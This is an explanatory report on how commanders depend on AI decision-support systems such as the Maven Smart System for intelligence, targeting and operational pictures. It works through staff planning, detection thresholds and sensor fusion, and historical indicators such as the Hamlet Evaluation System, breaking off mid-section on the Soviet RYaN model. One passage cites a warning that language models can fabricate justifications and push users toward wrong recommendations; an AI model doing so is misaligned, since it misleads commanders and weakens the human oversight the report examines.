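# Commanders' dependence on AI-generated intelligence, plans and operational pictures

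## What does a commander's staff do, and which parts can software now do?

A commander's staff is the group of officers and soldiers who do most of the work leading up to a commander's decision, such as gathering information, drafting plans and estimating supplies. Armies call this staff work. The commander holds the legal authority and answers for the result. In a US Army brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, an executive officer directs separate staff sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and communications.

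Armed forces now give parts of this work to decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends while a human formally makes the decision. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies the term to tools that turn large volumes of data into recommendations for military decision-makers at every level of command. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence, targeting and command that Palantir largely built. A commander who uses such a system keeps the same legal power but may see only what the software displays and choose only among the options it lists. This raises the question of how much of the decision still belongs to the commander. The same question arises with an all-human staff, so this section starts with the human procedure.

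### One decision, step by step

The US Army's standard planning procedure is the military decision-making process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, explains it in detail. The Army has since revised its manuals, and Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, announced a newer handbook, but the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) still treats the procedure as the primary planning process for divisions. Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to seize a bridge within three days.

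The mission arrives as an order from the higher headquarters. The commander gives initial guidance on how to divide the time, which steps to shorten and what reconnaissance may begin, and the executive officer draws up a timetable. At this stage the commander still sees nearly everything the staff sees, but the timetable already limits how many possibilities anyone will examine.

The staff next prepares the intelligence estimate. It studies the enemy, the terrain, the weather and the civilian population, sorts its material into facts and assumptions, and lists what it does not know. It then briefs the commander and proposes a statement of the problem. In the brigade's briefing, the state of the bridge may be reduced to one line on a slide, "intact, will bear tanks". The photographs behind that line stay with the intelligence section, as does the engineer who had doubts about one of the piers.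 During this step the staff also develops the criteria for judging plans, before any plan exists. Under the handbook, the commander is supposed to carry out his own analysis in parallel, so that he can check the staff's work against it.

Planners then develop courses of action, which are possible plans for the mission. They compare the strength of the two sides, check the ratio against historical minimums for the type of operation, and brainstorm. Each plan must be feasible with the time and resources available, acceptable in losses and risk, suitable to the commander's intent, clearly different from the others, and complete. If someone proposes crossing by boat upstream and a planner judges that the boats cannot arrive in time, the staff drops the proposal. The commander's briefing covers the reasoning for each surviving plan and at least two enemy plans, the most likely and the most dangerous,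 but the handbook's list of what to brief does not include the plans that failed these tests. The Center for Army Lessons Learned also warns staffs against the familiar practice of developing one good plan and surrounding it with "throwaway" alternatives.

Before comparing the remaining plans, the staff war-games each one, working through friendly action, enemy reaction and friendly counteraction. More plans may fail at this stage. The staff may hold a separate briefing on the war game if time allows. It then scores the plans that are left against its criteria, often in a table called a decision matrix, and chooses one to recommend. If the sections cannot agree, the executive officer chooses. The commander then receives a decision briefing that covers the assumptions, a summary of the war game, the advantages and disadvantages of each plan, and the staff's recommendation. The staff should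 also tell him about any significant disagreement.

At the approval step, the commander may accept a plan, modify one, substitute his own or reject them all. He is formally free to choose any of these, but the staff needs time to war-game a substitute or to start again if he rejects every plan. With a day left to reach the bridge, the recommended plan therefore has a large advantage over any that nobody has worked out yet. Once the commander has chosen, the staff writes the order, which gives subordinate units their tasks and the commander's intent but conveys almost none of the doubt that arose during planning.

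Real headquarters often fall short of this. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported that planning skills had declined significantly over the preceding decade, with units skipping steps under time pressure and sections working separately until someone told them to compile slides. The 2023 handbook is meant to correct similar failings, and the U.S. Army paper of 2026 describes divisions that struggle to staff their planning cells. A fair comparison therefore sets software against a tired, short-handed staff that may have skipped the war game.

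### Uncertainty absorption and real authority

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipient can then do little to check it and has to rely mainly on confidence in the source. Suppose an engineer reports that two photographs show a sound span and a third is blurred. The intelligence section writes that the bridge is probably usable, and the briefing slide reads "intact". Each person has honestly done a staff's job, which is to spare the next reader some work, and a commander who insisted on all the evidence would need as many hours as the staff put in. But summarising shifts influence over the decision to the people who do it.

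Economics offers a more exact account of where that influence goes. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Information separates the two. In the basic version of their model, a superior learns what the available options are worth with probability E, and a subordinate learns it with probability e. An informed superior picks the option she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, since some options are disastrous and a blind choice would be worse. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability

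(1 − E) × e.

Suppose, for illustration, that e = 0.8. If the commander masters the problem six times in ten (E = 0.6), the staff are in control 32 per cent of the time. If overwork cuts E to 0.1, that figure rises to 72 per cent, even though the commander's right to overrule the staff has not changed.

Aghion and Tirole link a subordinate's real authority to several conditions, including overload and urgency of decision, both of which are common in a wartime headquarters. In their account, more real authority for subordinates encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. Accepting a good staff's proposal unexamined can be sensible when the staff wants what the commander wants. In the terms of their model, the commander's parallel analysis keeps E, the probability that the superior is informed enough to judge the options independently, above zero.

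### The six functions of a decision-support system

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an AI decision-support system by six functions. The examples below are from the study.

| Function | What the software does | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Collects and connects incoming data in a constantly updated store | Combining sensor reports, imagery, unit positions and weather |
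| Generate | Produces information suited to one user's role | Showing a logistics planner which units will probably run short of ammunition, with options for resupply |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watch officer arranging a screen around one assigned task |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow a decision | Sending target data and fire orders to artillery units after a human approves |
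| Share | Gives other authorised users the same information | Redacting a report to match the recipient's clearance |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Drawing the status of gun units from the Army's artillery control system and returning orders to it |

These functions play a part in every step of the bridge decision. Ingesting and generating cover much of the intelligence estimate and, where the software proposes options, some of the work on courses of action. Sharing supplies the common operational picture, the display a headquarters uses to follow friendly forces, enemies and civilians. Automating and interfacing cover the order. *Beyond Targeting* leaves approval to humans, but some of the discarding that comes before approval now happens inside the software, through the choice of which data to connect and which results to show. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026)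 separates systems that process intelligence from systems that recommend targets, because the two raise different difficulties. A mistake in processing intelligence enters the decision earlier, and every later step may build on it.

Software is further along in some of these tasks than in others. The best-known result is in targeting, where Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers only staff size, so it doesn't show whether the smaller team chose targets as well as the larger one. The two other applications in their study, ammunition resupply and the daily schedule of air missions, are proposals. They argue that comparable scheduling software already runs commercial parcel delivery, and that the main obstacle is that the necessary data sits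 in the spreadsheets and slides of individual units.

### What changes when the staff is software

A commander who trusts a summary from Maven is in the same logical position as one who trusts a summary from an intelligence officer. The practical differences begin with scale and speed. IAPS notes that systems built on the most capable AI can process information faster and in greater quantity than human analysts. More material is therefore summarised than any person could reread. Speed could still help the commander. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce an ammunition delivery plan in minutes, and they point out that a headquarters could use the hours saved to review the plan and explore alternatives. It could equally use them to act sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that leaders who see fast software will underestimate the time and people that judgement still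 needs. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, describes a related risk that technology will drive human decisions when people and machines work together at different paces. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a plan that arrives in minutes lowers E unless someone makes sure the commander has the time needed to understand it.

Staff and software are harder to compare on opacity, since people cannot fully explain their own judgements either. But a commander learns over months which officers exaggerate and which hedge, while software gives him less to judge by. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that image classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence, and that users generally lack tools to detect such failures automatically. An earlier CSET report, published in April 2025, states that some questions, such as what the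 enemy will do, have no certain answer because accurate models of human behaviour in war do not exist. Drawing a forecast of enemy movement as a crisp arrow on a map hides much of this uncertainty.

Another risk is that headquarters running the same model on the same feed may all make the same mistake at once, whereas human staffs will misread situations in somewhat different ways. By early 2026, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, every US combatant command (the top-level headquarters that run American operations by region or function) had licences for Maven. Users build their own displays and may draw on different data, so the risk of common errors is limited to the models and feeds they share.

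When software replaces staff work, the commander also loses someone to question. A commander can ask an intelligence officer how she knows the bridge is intact, and notice when she hesitates. Staff must also report serious disagreement, but a single software recommendation comes without dissenting views unless designers build in a way to produce them. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can answer follow-up questions, but CSET cautions that they can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Officers can still check some of the software's work. Maven lets users validate the labels that AI attaches to data, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. An officer who validated the label on the bridge can vouch for it, but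 may not know why the system ranked one route above another.

Software can also make assessments easier to check. A slide marked "intact" has usually lost its link to the photographs, while a database can keep that link so that anyone with a minute to spare can look at them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept this in theory but fear that officers will check less anyway, because they believe the system has already done it. If they are right, a link to the evidence protects a commander only where somebody has the time and the habit to open it. INSS, the strategic research institute of the US National Defense University, concludes more broadly that effective control requires human influence throughout the forming of a decision, and that concentrating authority at a single point does not provide it.

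### Terms for reliance on machine advice

Automation bias means relying on machine advice more than its accuracy warrants. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call it well documented in academic and operational studies, and it produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the brigade drives to a bridge that the display marks as intact and finds it down. An error of omission is failing to act or look because the machine gave no prompt, as when nobody sends a patrol to the far bank because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting machine advice that should be followed, as when a commander who saw the system fail once ignores its next, correct warning.

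Calibrated trust means relying on each piece of advice as much as its actual reliability warrants, rather than trusting all advice moderately. The same system may deserve near-total reliance when it counts vehicles in clear desert imagery and very little when it predicts an enemy commander's next move. The user therefore needs to know how reliable each output is, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco judge that the confidence scores now accompanying many outputs are often dubious.

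## How does software turn sensor reports into the picture a commander sees?

The symbols on a commander's screen come from intelligence fusion, the combining of reports from many sensors and sources into one assessment. Software does this in roughly six steps. It takes in data, detects objects, drops detections below a confidence threshold, matches reports that concern the same object, retires old reports and draws what remains on a map. Real systems overlap these steps, and armed forces keep most of the details secret. Each step can lose a real object or add a false one, and the finished map rarely shows these errors. Suppose a headquarters is hunting an enemy's mobile missile launchers.

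### Data intake and detection

Maven's inputs include satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since.

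A launcher is left off the picture at this step if the only report of it is in a spreadsheet that nobody has connected to the software, or if jamming cuts the link to the drone overhead. Mistyped coordinates or data planted by the enemy can add false launchers. A simple map doesn't show that a report is missing. Ground that a drone has searched and found empty looks the same as ground that no drone has visited, unless the display also marks where and when sensors have looked.

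Next, a computer-vision model, a program trained on labelled images, detects objects by searching the pictures for patterns that resemble those in its training set. In Maven, the detected objects appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. The model may miss a launcher under netting or mistake a lorry carrying a long pipe for one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained on European or winter images that then has to find tanks in a desert. They also warn that a model trained on sharp images may do badly if only blurred ones are available in combat.

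Such failures have occurred with Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps described noticing an algorithm's performance drop as the weather changed, and working with the developers to improve it. The organisers of an exercise can count the targets an algorithm misses because they know where the targets are, but nobody has a complete list of targets in a war.

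Decoys are a harder case because a detector that responds to shape will put a box around both a real tank and an inflatable one. When the corps first tried the system in 2020, an algorithm identified an inflatable tank in commercial satellite imagery, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That tank was a practice target, but armies also use inflatable tanks to deceive.

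An officer who doubts a box on the map can open the image behind it and often reject a false detection. If the model missed a launcher, the map has no box for the officer to open. Checking the map therefore protects a commander much better against acting on false objects than against overlooking real ones.

### The confidence threshold

Each detection carries a confidence score, and someone has to choose the minimum score for the software to show it on the map. Suppose the sensors cover 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers and the rest are lorries, fuel tankers and farm machinery. At a loose threshold, the detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other objects. The map then shows 0.90 × 100 = 90 real launchers and 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 false ones. At a stricter threshold, the detector finds 60 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent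 of the other objects, so the map shows 60 real launchers and about 50 false ones.

| Rule for showing a symbol | Real launchers shown | False launchers shown | Launchers missing | Share of symbols that are right | Share of all 10,000 objects classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 90 | 198 | 10 | 31% | 97.9% |
| Strict threshold | 60 | about 50 | 40 | 55% | 99.1% |
| Two independent sensors, both at the loose threshold, agree | 81 | about 4 | 19 | 95% | 99.8% |

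The strict map omits 40 launchers and the loose one omits 10, but officers cannot discover this by checking the symbols on the screen. The strict map looks better to them because it has about 110 symbols instead of 288, and if they check a sample, more than half turn out to be real instead of fewer than a third.

Tightening the threshold removes nearly 150 false launchers and 30 real ones. A strike planner who fears bombing a farmer's fuel tanker may consider that a good trade, but an air defence officer, who can expect fire from any launcher that is missed, probably won't. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides part of this risk before the commander looks at the map.

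A headquarters that knows its detector's error rates can at least estimate how many launchers are missing. If L is the true number, the strict threshold should produce

0.6 × L + 0.005 × (10,000 − L)

symbols. Setting this equal to 110 gives an L of about 100, so some 40 launchers are absent from the map, although the sum cannot tell anyone where they are. It also goes wrong if the error rates come from tests in different terrain or weather.

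The share of false symbols also depends on how rare launchers are. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the same detector at the loose threshold would show 9 real ones and about 200 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of the symbols would be right. A crew that learned to trust the system in a region full of launchers could be badly misled in a region with few, even though the software had not changed.

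### Matching reports and retiring old ones

The last row of the table shows why armies want fusion. When two sensors make independent mistakes, requiring them to agree leaves 81 real launchers and about 4 false ones, which is better than the strict threshold on both counts. Before any report, the odds that a given object is a launcher are 1 to 99. A detection multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. The odds become 45 to 99, which is a probability of 31 per cent. A second independent detection multiplies the odds by 45 again and raises the probability to 95 per cent.

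The second multiplication is valid only if the second report is independent of the first. If one drone's video reaches the headquarters by two routes, or if an analyst's summary of the video arrives as a separate intelligence report, both reports come from a single observation. The probability is still 31 per cent, however many sources the display shows. A good decoy causes a similar error, because it can fool both sensors for the same reason. A count of data sources, such as Maven's 179, does not show how many of them overlap.

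Software also has to decide which reports describe the same object. Suppose a drone reports a launcher, and a satellite reports one 300 metres away. If each sensor's position is typically off by 200 metres, two reports of the same parked launcher will typically differ by about √(200² + 200²), or 280 metres, so it is reasonable to merge them. But the same rule will merge reports of two launchers parked 300 metres apart, and the map will show only one. A tighter rule would keep those two separate, but would sometimes split a single launcher into two. In both cases the symbols on the map look normal, and an officer can find the mistake only by going back to the original reports.

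Sensor reports also go out of date. A launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres if it can move freely. If the software keeps the old symbol, the map shows a launcher where there may be none, and a new detection elsewhere may add a second symbol for the same vehicle. Deleting symbols after an hour would also remove launchers that never moved. A plain dot doesn't show a report's age, but designers can fade the symbol, print the time of the last report or draw a circle that grows with time. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes Maven's screens as sharing a "live, synchronized view", but synchronising screens only ensures that everyone sees the same latest report, however old it is.

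### What reaches the screen

The display filters the information further. Besides the yellow boxes for possible targets, Maven uses blue outlines for friendly forces and no-strike zones, Tom's Hardware reports. A clinic missing from the no-strike data gets no outline, which a commander could mistake for permission to strike.

Officers may also see different maps of the same ground. Maven can restrict data and change the interface according to a user's role or clearance, which Probasco says helped NATO members join an exercise in 2023. But an ally's screen may not show a launcher known only from a secret source, and a notice that something has been withheld might itself give away the secret. Such systems also choose what to send to users with poor connections, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

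### Maven's development and functions

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. One product of the project is the Maven Smart System, the map-based platform. The XVIII Airborne Corps developed it through exercises known as Scarlet Dragon, in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback that involved at least 21 companies, according to Probasco. At first, passing the data on the inflatable tank to a Marine missile unit took more than 12 hours. Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that it later took under a minute. Passing the data faster does not help establish whether the target is real.

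Maven was built to help analysts handle more data than they could review themselves. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled in March 2026 that analysts had spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are a founder's recollection rather than a measurement, but other evidence also suggests a backlog. CSIS reports that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, and an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

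The older picture therefore had large gaps of its own. If nobody would have watched the footage, even the strict detector in the example adds 60 launchers that the headquarters would have missed. The same applies to text. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports officials' claim that Maven processes about 6 million pages a day. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

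Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that moving from a detection to a strike had previously involved "eight or nine systems", with people carrying detections from one to another by hand. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, he puts the number of replaced systems at "six, eight, ten", so the figure is approximate. Joining the systems removes the errors and delays caused by copying data between them, but it also removes the points where a person handling the data might have noticed a mistake.

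Besides drawing the map, Maven can help users choose weapons and order strikes. CSIS describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations, in which a user selects a detected target and the software lists aircraft or other weapons in the area. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm can also propose and rank them, and the user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same platform. The software can rank weapons for use against a false launcher that passes the threshold, just as it can for a real one.

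Large language models add another layer of summary. According to Palantir's documents, Maven Threads analyses documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio lets users build assistants that draw on their unit's own information, and Maven Logic lets them build functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. Those patterns could reveal an enemy unit's routine. But if two-thirds of the detections are false, as they are at the loose threshold, some of the patterns will come from the errors. Palantir published one demonstration of these tools in 2023, but it showed an illustrative scenario for planned features, so it isn't evidence of how they perform.

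The language model behind these functions may change. Anthropic's Claude powered them until 2026, when the Pentagon, in a contract dispute, ordered its suppliers to remove it from their military products. Anthropic challenged the order in court. Palantir claims that its software works with models from different companies, but a replacement model may summarise the same reports differently, and users would have to learn its faults.

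### How far Maven has spread

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). About 20,000 people were using it by May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the increase partly to the war with Iran, in which US forces used the system for targeting.

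These official totals do not show how heavily people rely on the system, though the Marine Corps gives a little more detail. Some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training meeting in August 2026, and an agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves. Terrill writes that the Corps has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Units therefore write part of the picture in the same software that displays it, whereas their reports once reached headquarters separately and could have contradicted the map.

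On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes his argument that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing". The deadline was 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Eight days before the deadline, Harper wrote that Feinberg had directed the transition but did not report that it was complete. The order also moved oversight of Maven from the NGA, which had produced the computer-vision models, to Stanley's office.

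### NATO, Ukraine and China

NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for its military headquarters in Europe and announced in June 2026 that the system had reached full technical and operational readiness. Germany and France have not introduced it in their own forces. In April the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it because he found it unthinkable that a private company's employees should have access to a national military database. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report that draws on Reuters, also includes a reply from Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive. He said that customers have full operational control, that neither the company nor the US government can switch the system off remotely, and that it can run without Palantir staff.

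Those are a supplier's assurances, and they concern access to the software. A headquarters that fully controls its copy can still depend on other countries for satellite images and on detection models trained on data it did not choose.

Ukraine's Delta is also a shared battle map, built from drone and satellite data and reports by people on the ground. It grew out of work by a volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, and the government formally adopted it in 2023. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco class it with Maven as a decision-support system but note that the systems differ substantially. Human reports go through the same steps as sensor data. If two villagers describe the same launcher from opposite sides of a hill, the map can show two launchers. A soldier's report also goes out of date as quickly as a drone's.

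Much less is reliably known about China. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco refer to Chinese experiments with decision-support systems at the strategic and tactical levels. Experiments do not show which systems Chinese units use daily or how well those systems work, so there is no sound basis for ranking Chinese systems above or below Maven.

### Published accuracy and independent tests

Public figures for Maven's detection accuracy are few and old. The project sent its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 to identify objects in video from ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. In tests reported in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts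 working with the XVIII Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside the desert settings that dominated its training data.

The two results do not show that Maven got worse, since the tasks and images differed. It is also unclear what "accuracy" measures in either case. In the launcher example, the loose detector finds 90 per cent of launchers, but only 31 per cent of the symbols it produces are correct. It still classifies 97.9 per cent of all objects correctly, and a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent correctly. To judge a map, a commander needs the first two figures for the local terrain and current weather.

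No newer public figure for detection accuracy appears to exist. Recent official claims are about speed and volume, and the three described here include no error rate. According to Defense One, Stanley told an audience that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with detections already marked. The NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an account of a V Corps exercise from the US military's media service, DVIDS, calls Maven a "digital spotter" that handles information at a scale beyond human ability.

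Contractors' figures have the same gap. ECS, a main contractor on the project since 2017, says in ExecutiveBiz's *ECS' John Heneghan on Supporting NGA's Maven Program* that it has delivered 1,500 models and validated 2,000, but the article does not give the validation results. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since 2024 "by all accounts" and that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour. The improvement is plausible after two more years of development, but both claims rest largely on the accounts of people who build, buy or run the system.

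Outside researchers have examined other questions about Maven. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. Their best-known finding, the 20-person targeting team, is about staff size. The Pentagon's independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports to Congress on whether systems work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has chapters on other command software, such as the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, but none on Maven.

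Classified or internal tests of Maven may well exist, and it was not yet due to become a program of record in the year DOT&E covered. But DOT&E's ratings of other equipment are a reason to want a public result. Of the 11 systems whose operational effectiveness it could judge that year, it rated four effective, four partly effective and three not effective. Over the previous nine years it rated 89 of 167 effective, so the services' wish to field a system has been a poor predictor of whether it would pass.

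## Have computerised indicators misled commanders before?

Commanders have used computer-generated indicators since the 1960s. Investigators later compared several of these indicators with other evidence, but nobody has yet done this publicly for Maven. The cases include false warnings that officers rightly rejected and correct data that a warship's crew wrongly disregarded.

### Letter grades for Vietnamese hamlets

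In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, asked the CIA for a computer system that would measure progress in the South Vietnamese countryside. Until then the favourite measure had been the body count, the number of people US forces had killed, which gave very little indication of whom the rest of the population supported. Field officers also wrote narrative reports, some of them hundreds of pages long, but few commanders read them, according to Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*. The new Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) ran from January 1967 to 1973. Its designers hoped that standard grades would limit American prejudice against the Vietnamese and the temptation to report good news.

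Every month the American adviser in each district graded each of its hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village, on 18 indicators from A (best) to E. Half of the indicators concerned security, such as guerrilla attacks, and the other half covered administration, welfare and the economy. A computer averaged the grades, and a map printed the result as a single letter. Suppose guerrillas entered a hamlet most nights, so that it earned a D on all nine security indicators, but it had a good school and clinic and earned a B on the other nine. Counting A as 5 and E as 1, its average was

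(9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 3,

which is a C. A hamlet with a C on everything looked the same.

The indicators were proxies for what McNamara wanted to know. The education indicator gave credit for government schools but ignored strong private ones. Some advisers misread the instructions and gave hamlets an E for medical services because no military medical team had visited, although a good government clinic was a short ride away. The computer could not detect these errors.

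*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) tested the grades for the US Army. From August 1967, the researchers questioned advisers in 40 districts, while Vietnamese interviewers who appeared to be working on something else spoke to 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned the interviews into their own grades and compared them with the advisers'. On the scale they used, 1 means the two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

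| Advisers' grades compared with | All factors | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' answers | 0.07 | not enough information | not enough information |
| Hamlet chiefs' answers | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The researchers' own judgement | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The advisers' grades were within one letter of the residents' in 68.9 per cent of hamlets, only slightly more than the 66.8 per cent expected by chance.

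Pool and colleagues still judged the system basically sound nationally and by district, and reasonably reliable on security trends, though not for individual indicators in a single hamlet. They noted that they had measured agreement between observers, because nobody had a true measure of government control to compare the grades with. Even the agreement on security is weaker evidence than it looks, because an adviser and a chief who agreed may have been repeating one opinion. Three-quarters of the advisers named the district chief as a source, and nearly half named village and hamlet chiefs. The interviewers also stayed out of hamlets graded E or under guerrilla control, which were too dangerous to enter.

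Danger also kept the advisers away. In districts they considered insecure, 7 of 11 advisers visited fewer than 60 per cent of their hamlets, compared with 3 of 14 in the districts they considered safest. The grades were therefore based on less observation in the places where commanders most needed to know what was happening.

It is unclear whether advisers inflated their grades to please their superiors. Belcher, citing a 1972 study, describes pressure on them to show improvement. Pool and colleagues looked for inflation in 1967 and found no evidence of it. Only one of the 40 advisers said he considered how his superior would react to a grade, and provincial staff denied judging advisers by their scores. Both groups had a reason to deny inflation, although the interviews were anonymous.

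The same study offers a less sinister explanation for inflated grades. In 7 of 28 districts the adviser's average was more than one letter above the researchers', and in only one was it more than one letter below. The optimism was concentrated in the development grades, which made up half of the average. Of the 12 advisers without language training, 6 were too optimistic by this measure, compared with 1 of the 16 who had it. None of the 9 districts with a civilian adviser had inflated grades. The numbers are small, and the researchers' grades could also be wrong, but the pattern suggests that many advisers missed bad news because they could not understand the people who might have told them.

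Pool and colleagues argued that a constant upward bias would leave trends intact. This is true if the bias is constant, but advisers rotated, and half of those sampled changed some of their predecessor's grades in their first month. When headquarters revised the system in May 1967, the share of districts reporting changes jumped to between 68 and 91 per cent in June. A general looking at the totals could not tell whether a hamlet had become safer or just had a new adviser. The researchers proposed that advisers put an asterisk beside any grade they had changed because they had learned more about the hamlet, not because anything new had happened there.

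The people closest to the system often doubted it. Some staff at corps headquarters, the level above the provinces, said that the grades could not be trusted. Most senior officers there did not know the system well and usually ignored it, except to have a junior officer extract material for briefings. The numbers still reached Washington, and in late 1967 officials used the totals to say that about two-thirds of South Vietnamese lived in reasonably secure areas. At the end of January 1968 communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. The attacks destroyed public confidence in the claim of steady progress that the grades had supported, although they did not refute the grades of individual hamlets, since most of the targets were urban.

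### Counting trucks in Laos

Belcher describes the advisers as human sensors, there to report on matters such as political loyalty that electronic devices could not detect. The US Air Force used electronic sensors for the simpler problem of tracking trucks. In its Igloo White programme, which began in 1967, aircraft dropped microphones and vibration detectors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a computer centre in Thailand, where analysts estimated the position and speed of truck convoys and sent bombers and gunships to attack them.

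The sensors could detect something heavy moving, but commanders wanted to know how much less material was arriving in South Vietnam. The Air Force reported how many trucks it had destroyed or damaged, based mostly on what crews saw at night from several thousand feet. If a truck was hit and stopped, a crew might count it as destroyed even if the driver had only fled into the trees. Mechanics could also repair many of the trucks that were damaged. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks in the 1970–71 dry season.

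Many people did not believe this. Senate staff who visited Laos in 1971 reported that the previous year's claim far exceeded the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. They also found that officials, including Air Force officers, routinely discounted the figures by about 30 per cent. Reconnaissance aircraft found few wrecks, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" came out at night and ate them.

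A discount of 30 per cent does little to correct a number that may be wrong by a factor of several. It let everyone go on using the count while believing they had been sceptical enough. An independent estimate of the supplies arriving in the South would have been a better test. A rough test came in March 1972, when North Vietnam began a large offensive with tanks and heavy artillery, much of it supplied along the roads that the Air Force had been bombing for years.

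The sensors may have detected traffic reasonably well, so the case is weak evidence against automated detection. The worst errors came later, when people counted a detection and an explosion as a destroyed truck, and then treated the number of destroyed trucks as a measure of the effect on the war.

### RYaN and the balance of power

The Soviet Union tried to compute the danger of a surprise American nuclear attack, which was much harder to observe. Most of the public detail comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, obtained its release in 2015 after a 12-year effort.

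The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, that it could no longer assess the balance between the two powers without such a model. The name RYaN, which the review spells VRYAN, comes from the Russian for a nuclear missile attack. About 200 employees entered data, and the software combined 40,000 weighted items covering military, economic and political strength. The designers reportedly chose the factors they believed had decided the Second World War. The Politburo received monthly reports.

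The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power relative to it:

score = 100 × Soviet power / American power.

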